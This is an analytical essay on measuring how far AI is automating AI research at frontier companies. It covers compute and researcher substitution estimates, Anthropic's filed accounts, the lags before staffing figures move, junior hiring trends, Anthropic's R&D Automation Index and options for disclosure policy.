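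Automation can also happen without raising the capital share. If agents replaced a quarter of the staff while chips became 40% cheaper, the company would spend 30 on people and 42 on compute. Its capital share would be 58%, slightly lower than before.

These examples assume that the company uses the same amount of compute whatever the price. If researchers could make up for missing compute, perhaps by designing better experiments, a company might respond to higher chip prices by buying far fewer chips and hiring more people. Its capital share could then fall. Whether higher chip prices raise or lower the share therefore depends on how easily people and compute can replace each other.

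### Can researchers replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure from AI companies' past choices whether a large supply of automated researchers could keep accelerating AI progress without more chips. If every good idea eventually needs a large experiment, the automated researchers would soon be waiting for compute.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how much a company changes its mix of compute and researchers when their relative price changes. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimizing its research costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, economists call the two inputs substitutes, and compute takes a larger share of the budget as it gets cheaper because the company buys so much more of it. When σ is below 1, they are complements,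 and compute's share falls as it gets cheaper.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. For pay, they used DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps with job postings, visa data and salary websites. Their basic equation is

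ln(research compute per employee) = company constant + σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute)

The company constant removes lasting differences between companies, so the estimate of σ comes mainly from changes within each company over time. The estimate is 2.58, which means that if pay doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee. On this evidence, compute and researchers can easily be substituted for each other.

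The second version of the model counts experiments instead of raw compute. As frontier models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs more compute too. Whitfill and Wu therefore measure how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford, which is its research compute divided by its training compute, times a constant for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. That adds a term for training compute to the equation:

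ln(research compute per employee) = company constant + σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, people and experiments couldn't replace each other at all, so extra researchers, human or artificial, would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

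The estimates conflict because the price of compute fell sharply relative to pay, while the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than pay. If a unit of compute becomes ten times cheaper but frontier models need a hundred times as much of it, a frontier experiment costs ten times more. While these prices were changing, companies shifted spending from people to compute. That shift looks like substitution if the estimate uses the price of compute, since companies were buying more of something that had become cheap. If it uses the price of a frontier experiment, companies kept paying for something that had become expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

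Sampling error doesn't explain the difference. Even with the larger of the two margins of error that Whitfill and Wu report, each estimate is more than two standard errors from 1, on opposite sides. The choice between them depends on which version describes AI research better. The second accounts more realistically for the need for large experiments, but its data are much worse.

The main problem is that companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, and they warn that the estimate from the second version could be badly wrong as a result. The second version explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is less impressive because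 training compute is on both sides of its equation.

The headcounts include all staff, which is a problem unless researchers' share of the total stays constant. That would be a poor assumption for 2025 and 2026, when go-to-market jobs took a growing share of openings at OpenAI and Anthropic. The pay data are based on the assumption that salary is always 40% of total pay, which is also hard to believe after the recent rise in stock awards.

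Two later papers cite the study, but neither produces a new estimate. Chan and colleagues mention only the finding that people and frontier experiments are complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats a shortage of experimental compute as a possible bottleneck but leaves it out of its model, which is about when AI can do researchers' thinking. Better company data would help more than another model would.

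### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's prospectus contains some of those data. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so Anthropic's figures are the best available on how a company that does little besides frontier AI splits its spending between people and compute.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

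TechRadar reports that Anthropic's staff costs were $4.8 billion over nine months, including $1.711 billion in the third quarter, so the first half cost about $3.1 billion. These figures cover all employees, including salespeople, but exclude restricted stock units that Anthropic hasn't yet recorded as an expense. If Anthropic records the $23.7 billion of these units evenly over the expected 2.1 years, they would add about $5.6 billion to each half-year.

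The capital share depends heavily on which of these costs to include.

| What counts as research pay | People | Compute | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of recorded pay | $1.5bn | $5.9bn | 79% |
| All recorded pay | $3.1bn | $5.9bn | 66% |
| Half of pay, with unrecorded stock | $4.4bn | $5.9bn | 58% |
| All pay, with unrecorded stock | $8.7bn | $5.9bn | 40% |

The research staff's share of total pay, taken here as one half, is a guess. Technical staff were 56% of employees. Some of them don't do research, but those who do may earn more than average. The compute figure is also uncertain because it includes salespeople's use of Claude. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

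A range of 21% to 60% for the labour share is too wide to tell whether automation should raise or lower the number of researchers. At 60%, research staff would grow if each 1% fall in the cost of research increased the amount of research by more than about 1.7%. At 21%, the increase would have to exceed about 4.8%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites American data that put the labour share of R&D overall at around 70%. Anthropic's research is probably more compute-heavy than that, but training very large models would make it so even if the company used no agents.

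How companies account for stock pay will also affect the trend. When Anthropic goes public and starts to record stock pay as an expense, the capital share in its accounts will fall sharply, and readers could mistake this for a sign that people are replacing AI.

#### Two trends in the same accounts

The accounts don't give research pay separately for both years, but they do allow a company-wide comparison. Personnel costs in the third quarter of 2026 were 3.5 times their level a year earlier. Over the same period, compute costs rose from about $2.05 billion to $9.86 billion, based on the half-year figures and the nine-month totals in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Compute's share of combined personnel and compute costs therefore rose from 81% to 85%.

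That increase may reflect the price of compute rather than agents replacing people. CNN Chile also reports that $5 billion of the compute was short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under Anthropic's long contracts. If the short-term price was twice the contract price, buying the same capacity at the contract price would have put the share at 81%, the same as a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, emphasises that the same $5 billion was a main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

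Compute fell as a share of Anthropic's total operating expenses. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts it at $7.33 billion of $12.65 billion (58%) in 2025 and $18.8 billion of $34.5 billion (55%) in the first nine months of 2026. Sales and marketing, which includes the cut taken by cloud partners, grew 16-fold in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for its donation programme in the third quarter, but neither expense depends on who does the research.

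Anthropic's compute spending is likely to rise steeply whether or not agents take over more research, because the company agreed to much of it well in advance. According to CNN Chile, $69.8 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, and nearly all its commitments are for compute and infrastructure. By comparison, its annualized third-quarter compute bill is about $39 billion.

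### Counting researchers properly

Because the capital share is ambiguous, Chan and colleagues suggest combining it with other figures. One is Metric 11, which covers the number and seniority of AI researchers and the spread of their performance, with headcount broken down by team. It would separate researchers from other staff, which almost none of the public figures do, by excluding people who build products on existing AI systems and those in business, operations, marketing and legal roles.

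The exclusions still leave difficult cases. Engineers who build a coding agent are making a product, but the company's researchers also use it to automate their work. It is also unclear whether the definition covers xAI's tutors, who produce training data, or the outside suppliers who build training environments for Anthropic. If a company replaced 50 of its own engineers with 50 at a supplier, Metric 11 would show a fall in research staff even though people were still doing the work.

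Staff numbers also matter for safety, because if AI let a company halve its research staff, fewer people would be available to check what the AI agents were doing. A breakdown by team would show whether the company had cut its safety researchers while expanding the team that trains its largest models, which a total can't show.

Measuring the spread of performance among researchers is meant to detect AI tools that help some far more than others. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring performance by completed goals, code commits, salaries or compute budgets, but admit that none captures research well. A researcher can seem unproductive for a long time before a breakthrough, and credit for teamwork is hard to assign. Salaries also respond to rivals' bids and share prices, as Meta's offers showed. Chan and colleagues warn that funding, the job market or a new strategy can change headcount too.

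Metric 11 can't show changes in how researchers spend their time, such as a move from writing code to reviewing it. To detect these changes, Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies the activity on researchers' screens. It would separate work such as designing experiments and debugging from directing agents and checking their output. A large shift towards directing and checking agents would be strong evidence of automation. But the software would miss work done away from the screen, such as thinking about a problem on a walk, and it couldn't measure how much mental effort an hour of reviewing takes.

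Internal compute use would indicate how much work AI agents do. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their compute among training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers and internal inference (running finished models for the company's own staff). If internal inference grows faster than customer use, the company is relying more on AI and not just getting bigger. At a company short of chips, though, the ratio of internal to customer use also depends on how much capacity managers are willing to take from customers.

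With all three, readers could distinguish cases that look alike in the accounts. Suppose a company's capital share rises by ten points. Automation is the obvious explanation if research headcount falls, the remaining researchers mostly supervise agents and internal inference triples, but not if the researchers work as they did before and the extra compute went into one very large training run.

### The case for better access, and what the law requires

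Toner and colleagues argue for better access to such indicators because a company might speed up its research enormously in secret. Outsiders might notice little until the company began using the resulting systems in the world, and by then they could have little chance to prepare. Participants in their workshop disagreed about how likely this was but broadly agreed that it was possible.

The data probably won't end the disagreement. People who expect rapid progress can explain a bottleneck as a problem that better software will soon fix, while those who expect slow progress can say that AI has automated only the easy tasks. The data would still help to distinguish some views of automation. One view is that AI takes over coding and experiments, but progress remains limited by the tasks it can't do. Another is that researchers keep finding new kinds of work that only people can do. Headcount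 could stay high in both cases, so an outsider would need to know whether researchers' tasks were changing.

AI laws have not required companies to publish these figures. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the two most notable measures, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, did little to make such indicators public. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to Chan and colleagues, and the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute. A developer can fully describe its risk management without reporting how many researchers it employs or what it pays them.

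Ordinary company and securities law has been more useful. It requires OpenAI's UK arm to report staff costs, and it required Anthropic to disclose its accounts before selling shares. But those rules exist to inform creditors and investors, so they don't require companies to report researchers separately from salespeople.

Investors may have a good reason to want companies to report how much of their research is automated. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI ("close the loop") and as a claim that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails. If that reading is right, the extent of research automation would help investors judge whether the business plan is working.

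Toner and colleagues set out several options for policymakers without strongly recommending any. Companies could disclose key indicators voluntarily or by law, with detailed figures going to the government and a more general report to the public. In the United States, they could report privately through existing partnerships with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, or the government could compel them to report using powers such as the Defense Production Act. Whistleblower protections could cover employees who see something alarming that isn't illegal, as SB 53 already does to some extent. Governments might collect intelligence on foreign companies that such rules don't reach.

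Mandates have drawbacks. Some participants with government experience said that frontier developers already shared information informally and quite willingly. A legal duty might instead put lawyers in charge of what companies tell the government, and a fixed list of indicators could soon be out of date. But informal sharing does not inform the public, and a company can stop it as soon as the information becomes embarrassing.

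### Confidential reports or industry totals

Companies have reasonable grounds to resist publishing all of this. The division of compute shows rivals how much a company can spend on experiments and what it prioritizes. Headcount by team might reveal a new research direction before any product exists. Chan and colleagues accept these objections and suggest that governments collect some metrics confidentially, including the capital share and the division of compute, and perhaps publish only industry totals. They suggest that outsiders estimate Metric 11 from public sources instead.

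It looks like a mistake for companies to leave outsiders to estimate how many researchers they employ. Public estimates differ even on OpenAI's total staff, and none gives a separate figure for its researchers. Publishing a yearly count of research staff by role and seniority would reveal much less to rivals than publishing how a company divides its compute, because rivals can already identify many of the researchers on LinkedIn and try to hire them.

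Industry totals protect secrets poorly when there are only about half a dozen companies. If five companies contribute to a total and one has published its own figure, each of the others can subtract that figure and its own to get the combined figure for the remaining three. Totals may also hide what a government needs to see. Suppose five companies have 1,000 researchers each. If one automates so much that it cuts its research staff to 500 while the other four grow to 1,125 each, the industry total stays at 5,000.

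Confidential reports from each company would avoid that problem, provided the government employs people who can interpret them. The public would have to trust the government's account of the reports.

Tracking researchers' time raises more serious privacy concerns than counting them. Software that classifies everything on an employee's screen could also help a manager decide whom to dismiss, and researchers who suspect this may change how they work. Pay and performance figures for a team of four could identify individuals. Companies could largely prevent this by reporting medians, merging small teams and omitting individual records.

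Companies might also manipulate the figures. Chan and colleagues worry that a company afraid of regulation will understate automation, while one that wants to attract investors has an incentive to overstate it. Keeping the reports confidential would remove the incentive to impress investors, but not the fear of regulation. A company could distort the figures just by changing definitions, for example by counting internal agents as part of customer service or reclassifying product engineers as researchers.

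Independent auditors could check the definitions, and comparing related figures can expose misreporting. Suppose a company loses 200 researchers to automation and relabels 200 product engineers as researchers to keep its research headcount constant. Its compute and time records would still show that the new "researchers" run hardly any experiments and spend their days on customers' software.

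## How long automation takes to show in staffing figures

Even an accurate count of a company's researchers, published every month, would mostly reflect decisions managers made months earlier. Before AI can change the number of people at a company, a tool has to improve, teams have to change how they work, and managers have to decide they need fewer recruits. The company then advertises fewer jobs, but people who already have offers keep arriving. Headcount departs from its earlier trend only after that, and outsiders usually find out even later.

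### From a better tool to a smaller headcount

AI tools can improve greatly in little more than a year. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI model can reproduce a published paper's results from the paper's code and data, as a junior researcher might. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. But such tools don't become good enough to do someone's job on a particular day, and Anthropic cautions that public benchmarks can't be used to measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

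Even when a model can do a task, people have to start using it, and Anthropic's economists found that actual use lags far behind what models could do in theory. The size of that gap doesn't show how many months adoption will take, because some tasks may stay with people for good. At Anthropic, work was already changing by August 2025, when some engineers surveyed by the company reported moving towards managing AI systems, and one noticed that junior colleagues asked fewer questions. When the company asked staff in April 2026 how AI had changed their working day, a fifth of the answers described a shift from doing the work to managing Claude, according to Token Runner.

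Automation that saves time doesn't immediately reduce hiring. 华尔街见闻 describes an Anthropic employee who used the time saved to hold 30% more customer meetings. As long as a team has useful work to fill the extra hours, its manager has little reason to ask for fewer people.

Managers at Anthropic changed their plans fairly quickly, between January and April 2026. A company that sets its hiring budget once a year could take much longer.

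The time between a job offer and a start date depends on the recruit. American employees usually give two weeks' notice, while British professional contracts often require one to three months. Non-compete clauses can add 6 to 12 months for some researchers. A recruit who needs a new H-1B visa generally can't start before October, although the employer applies in the spring. New graduates often accept a job in the autumn and start the following summer, so juniors may keep arriving long after a company has stopped recruiting them. The company could withdraw the offers, but that would deter other applicants it still wants.

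People whose work AI takes over may also stay on the payroll. Anthropic has set up an early warning system to track jobs at risk of disruption and prioritizes moving staff into other roles. Such moves protect employees but delay any fall in headcount. Layoffs reduce headcount much faster. Meta announced its 2026 cuts in late April and carried them out in May.

### Halving hiring at a company of 1,000

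A hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers, hires 50 a month and loses 100 a year. It decides to halve its hiring, but it has already made four months' worth of offers and honours them all.

| Months after the decision | Staff if hiring had not changed | Actual staff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,167 | 1,167 | 0 |
| 6 | 1,250 | 1,200 | 4% |
| 12 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 13% |
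| 24 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 25% |

After six months the company has 1,200 researchers instead of 1,250, a gap that an outside count could easily miss. After a year it has grown by 30%, and a newspaper might well report that it is expanding fast. Outsiders also have to guess at the figures in the middle column by extending the earlier trend.

If an outside count could be wrong by 10%, the gap would take almost ten months to exceed the error. If staff also took three months to update their LinkedIn profiles, an outsider would need about a year to detect the gap. A 10% error is optimistic, since published estimates of OpenAI's staff in the summer of 2026 ranged from 4,500 to more than 10,000.

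An outsider could instead count new recruits each month, because profiles usually give a start date. The number of recruits halves in the fifth month, which is much easier to spot than a 4% gap in headcount. But late updates can produce the same pattern at a company that hasn't changed its hiring. If half of new staff update their profiles at once and the other half after three months, a company that steadily hires 50 people a month will always appear to have hired only 25 in each of the last three months. To avoid this mistake, an analyst has to compare each month's first count with the first counts for earlier months, which exclude late updates.

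### Why Anthropic's junior share of staff trails its junior share of hires

The same arithmetic helps explain why the junior share of Anthropic's technical staff fell only from 21% to 14% while the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Anthropic roughly tripled in size in a year and the technical share of its staff fell from 61% to 56%, so its technical staff grew to about 2.75 times its earlier size (3 × 56/61).

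A company with 100 technical staff, 21 of them junior, would have 275 after growing 2.75-fold. For juniors to make up 14% of that total, or about 38 people, only 17 or 18 of the 175 hires (10%) would need to be junior. With the 2.5-fold growth implied by the headcounts in Anthropic's filing, 9% of hires would need to be junior. Hiring juniors at about the latest rate is therefore enough to bring their share of staff down to 14%.

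This calculation assumes that nobody leaves or gets promoted, applies one year's growth to a period of about a year and a half, and uses the same junior share for every group of hires. The last assumption is false, since 27% of hires were junior at the start. If that share fell steadily to 9% while technical staff grew at a constant rate, about 16.5% of all hires would have been junior, and the junior share of staff would have ended at 18% rather than 14%.

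Something else, most likely promotion, probably removed juniors from the count. To get from 18% to 14%, nearly a quarter of the juniors would have had to be promoted or leave. Promotions don't mean Claude has replaced anyone, so the junior share of staff is a worse measure of automation than the junior share of hires.

The junior share of technical staff will also keep falling after hiring has stopped changing. If 9% of new technical hires continue to be junior and technical staff doubles again, the share will drop from 14% to 11.5%. Someone who saw that drop in 2027 might conclude that AI was still displacing beginners at a growing rate, even though the junior share of new hires had not changed since mid-2026.

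### The sequence at Anthropic

Anthropic's publications are enough to date most of the chain. The table includes figures for the share of AI R&D that Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

| Date | What happened at Anthropic | When it was published |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | In a survey, more than half of engineers and researchers say they can fully hand over at most 20% of their work | December 2025 |
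| December 2025 | Postings for juniors begin to fall particularly sharply | October 2026 |
| January 2026 | Core technical departments discuss needing fewer juniors | October 2026 |
| February 2026 | Claude leads less than 1% of AI R&D | September 2026 |
| March 2026 | Agent hours overtake employees' hours | October 2026 |
| April 2026 | A third of machine-learning managers report hiring less because of AI | October 2026 |
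| August 2026 | Claude leads 26% of AI R&D | September 2026 |

The fall in junior postings was published ten months after it happened, and the managers' answers six months after they were given. The careers page was public throughout, so anyone who saved it every month and sorted the jobs by seniority could have noticed the change by early 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also hinted at it before the October study. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, he said the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

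A report can be published quickly and still give outsiders little evidence to examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. If people with access to the internal records are this uncertain, publishing staffing data sooner won't settle for outsiders how much AI R&D has accelerated.

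Anthropic's postings for juniors started falling sharply in December, a month before the discussions that supposedly explain the fall. Managers may have acted before the change was widely discussed. Companies often post fewer jobs in December, but a seasonal dip should have reversed in the new year, and this fall apparently didn't.

### How much research Claude leads

The figures for work that Claude leads come from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype that the company introduced in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as one of three measurements. The other two measure the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute.

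The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic rated its work from Slack messages and other internal records. At AL3, AI "collaborates", which Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* describes as doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4, it leads. By August, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D was at AL3 or above and 26% was at AL4. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

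An index of this kind avoids most of the delays in staffing figures. A company can start thousands of agents in a day but needs months to recruit a few hundred people. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, or roughly ten for every member of the company's technical staff. Between February and August, the share of work led by Claude rose by about 25 percentage points, while technical staff probably grew by more than half. Managers had mostly planned that hiring before Claude led much research. Any effect of August's level of automation on headcount would not show until 2027.

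However, the index can exaggerate progress because it counts only work that crosses a threshold. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all above it within a few months, and the index would jump.

Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work that AI produced. A rater that put 10% of tasks on the wrong side of the AL4 line would report 26% if Claude really led 20% of the work. It would correctly count 18 of the 20 percentage points and wrongly add 8 from the other 80.

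A constant tendency to exaggerate can't explain the rise, because the same rater would have reported at least 10% in February even if Claude had led nothing, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. Errors could still have increased, for instance if August had more borderline tasks or if Anthropic changed the model that does the ratings. Wider use of agents could also raise the index by itself, because agents leave written records of nearly everything they do, while a researcher who solves a problem in her head may leave none. Researchers could check this by rating a sample of their own projects without seeing the model's scores. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measurements.

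The index doesn't explain the fall in junior postings either, because Claude led almost none of Anthropic's AI R&D in February, two months after the sharp fall began. But an engineer can manage without a junior colleague even if AI doesn't lead the work. An assistant that does large chunks of work under close direction (AL3) already does much of what a beginner does, so AL3 may be the more important level for junior jobs. The postings also cover all technical roles, including product engineers, whose work the index leaves out.

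Later measurements may change for reasons unrelated to what Claude can do. Anthropic expects them to shift if companies agree to slow AI development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed.

### When hiring slows first

Staffing figures can also change before automation arrives. Managers who expect AI to take over some work soon may stop hiring for it now, as Altman said in January 2026 that OpenAI would. Headcount growth would then slow even if the automation never arrived.

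Junior jobs are the most exposed to such expectations. In the earlier discussion of pay, a senior researcher's work could be worth the most just before automation. For beginners it is the other way round, because the company pays for their training first and benefits later. Say that a junior engineer costs $100,000 more than she contributes in her first year, while colleagues teach her, and contributes $150,000 more than she costs in each of the next two. Over three years the company gains $200,000. But if there is a chance p that AI will make her work worthless after the first year, the expected gain in thousands of dollars is

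−100 + (1 − p) × 300

This is negative when p, the probability of automation, is above two thirds, so a manager who thinks automation is that likely should stop hiring juniors immediately, even if today's tools can't do any of their work.

Shibu reports that in March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write all the code for software engineers within a year. A manager at Anthropic who believed him had a reason to hire fewer beginners that spring, even though Claude could not yet replace them. This could explain some of the early fall in the junior share of hires, which began well before most staff could hand over much of their work to Claude. There is no direct evidence that it does, and the wider decline in junior hiring could explain the fall in those months at least as well.

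The April survey doesn't separate the two possibilities, because a manager could truthfully report hiring less "due to AI" in either case. Survey answers about AI's effects are also unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, refers to METR's earlier research on the difficulty of getting calibrated responses, meaning answers that are accurate on average. Clark is describing the present, since he thinks Claude already handles experiments for which senior researchers used to need large teams. But he has no more records than anyone else of the jobs that managers decided not to open.

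*The Entry Point Is Closing* applies the same idea to the wider economy. It argues that companies stopped filling junior jobs because they believed Amodei's predictions, and that unemployment figures could take years to show the effect. Its evidence is the 14% fall in the rate at which young people start work in exposed occupations, but the same fall would appear if AI had already taken over some of the work. *What's really taking white collar jobs* also suggests that employers are anticipating better tools, but it gives another cause of layoffs, a change to section 174 of the US tax code. The change made companies spread their deductions for research costs over several years, which made engineers more expensive in the short term. Congress restored immediate deductions for domestic research in 2025, so the tax change is a poor explanation for the fall in Anthropic's junior postings that December.

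When a team hires fewer juniors, its output, hours and use of contractors can help show whether the cause is automation or the expectation of it. If agents have taken over the juniors' tasks, output should hold up without longer hours or more contractors. If the manager was only anticipating better tools, the remaining staff will have to do the extra work, and hiring should recover if the tools are worse than expected, much as Meta dropped its second wave of layoffs.

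### Working back to a date

Anyone who wants to know when AI became good enough to slow headcount growth has to subtract all these delays from the date of the slowdown. The ranges below are rough guesses for a company that reduces hiring but doesn't dismiss anyone.

| Step | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Teams change how they work | 2 months | 12 months |
| Managers change their hiring plans | 1 month | 6 months |
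| People with existing offers arrive | 2 months | 6 months |
| The gap outgrows the error in outside counts | 3 months | 6 months |
| Public data catch up | 1 month | 3 months |
| Total | 9 months | 33 months |

If a slowdown became visible in January 2027, the tools would have become good enough between April 2024 and April 2026. If managers had instead acted a year before they expected the tools to be ready, and were right, the tools would become good enough between October 2026 and July 2027. If the managers were wrong, there would be no such date. Because of the delay before a slowdown shows, research staff could still be growing steadily at the end of 2026 even if the tools had become good enough early that year.

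The managers' decision is easier to date, because only the last three steps come after it. In both cases, it would fall between October 2025 and July 2026. Job postings narrow the range further, since a company can stop advertising a job within days of deciding not to fill it. Anthropic's postings suggest that its managers sharply reduced their demand for juniors around December 2025, either because Claude could already do the work or because the managers thought it soon would.
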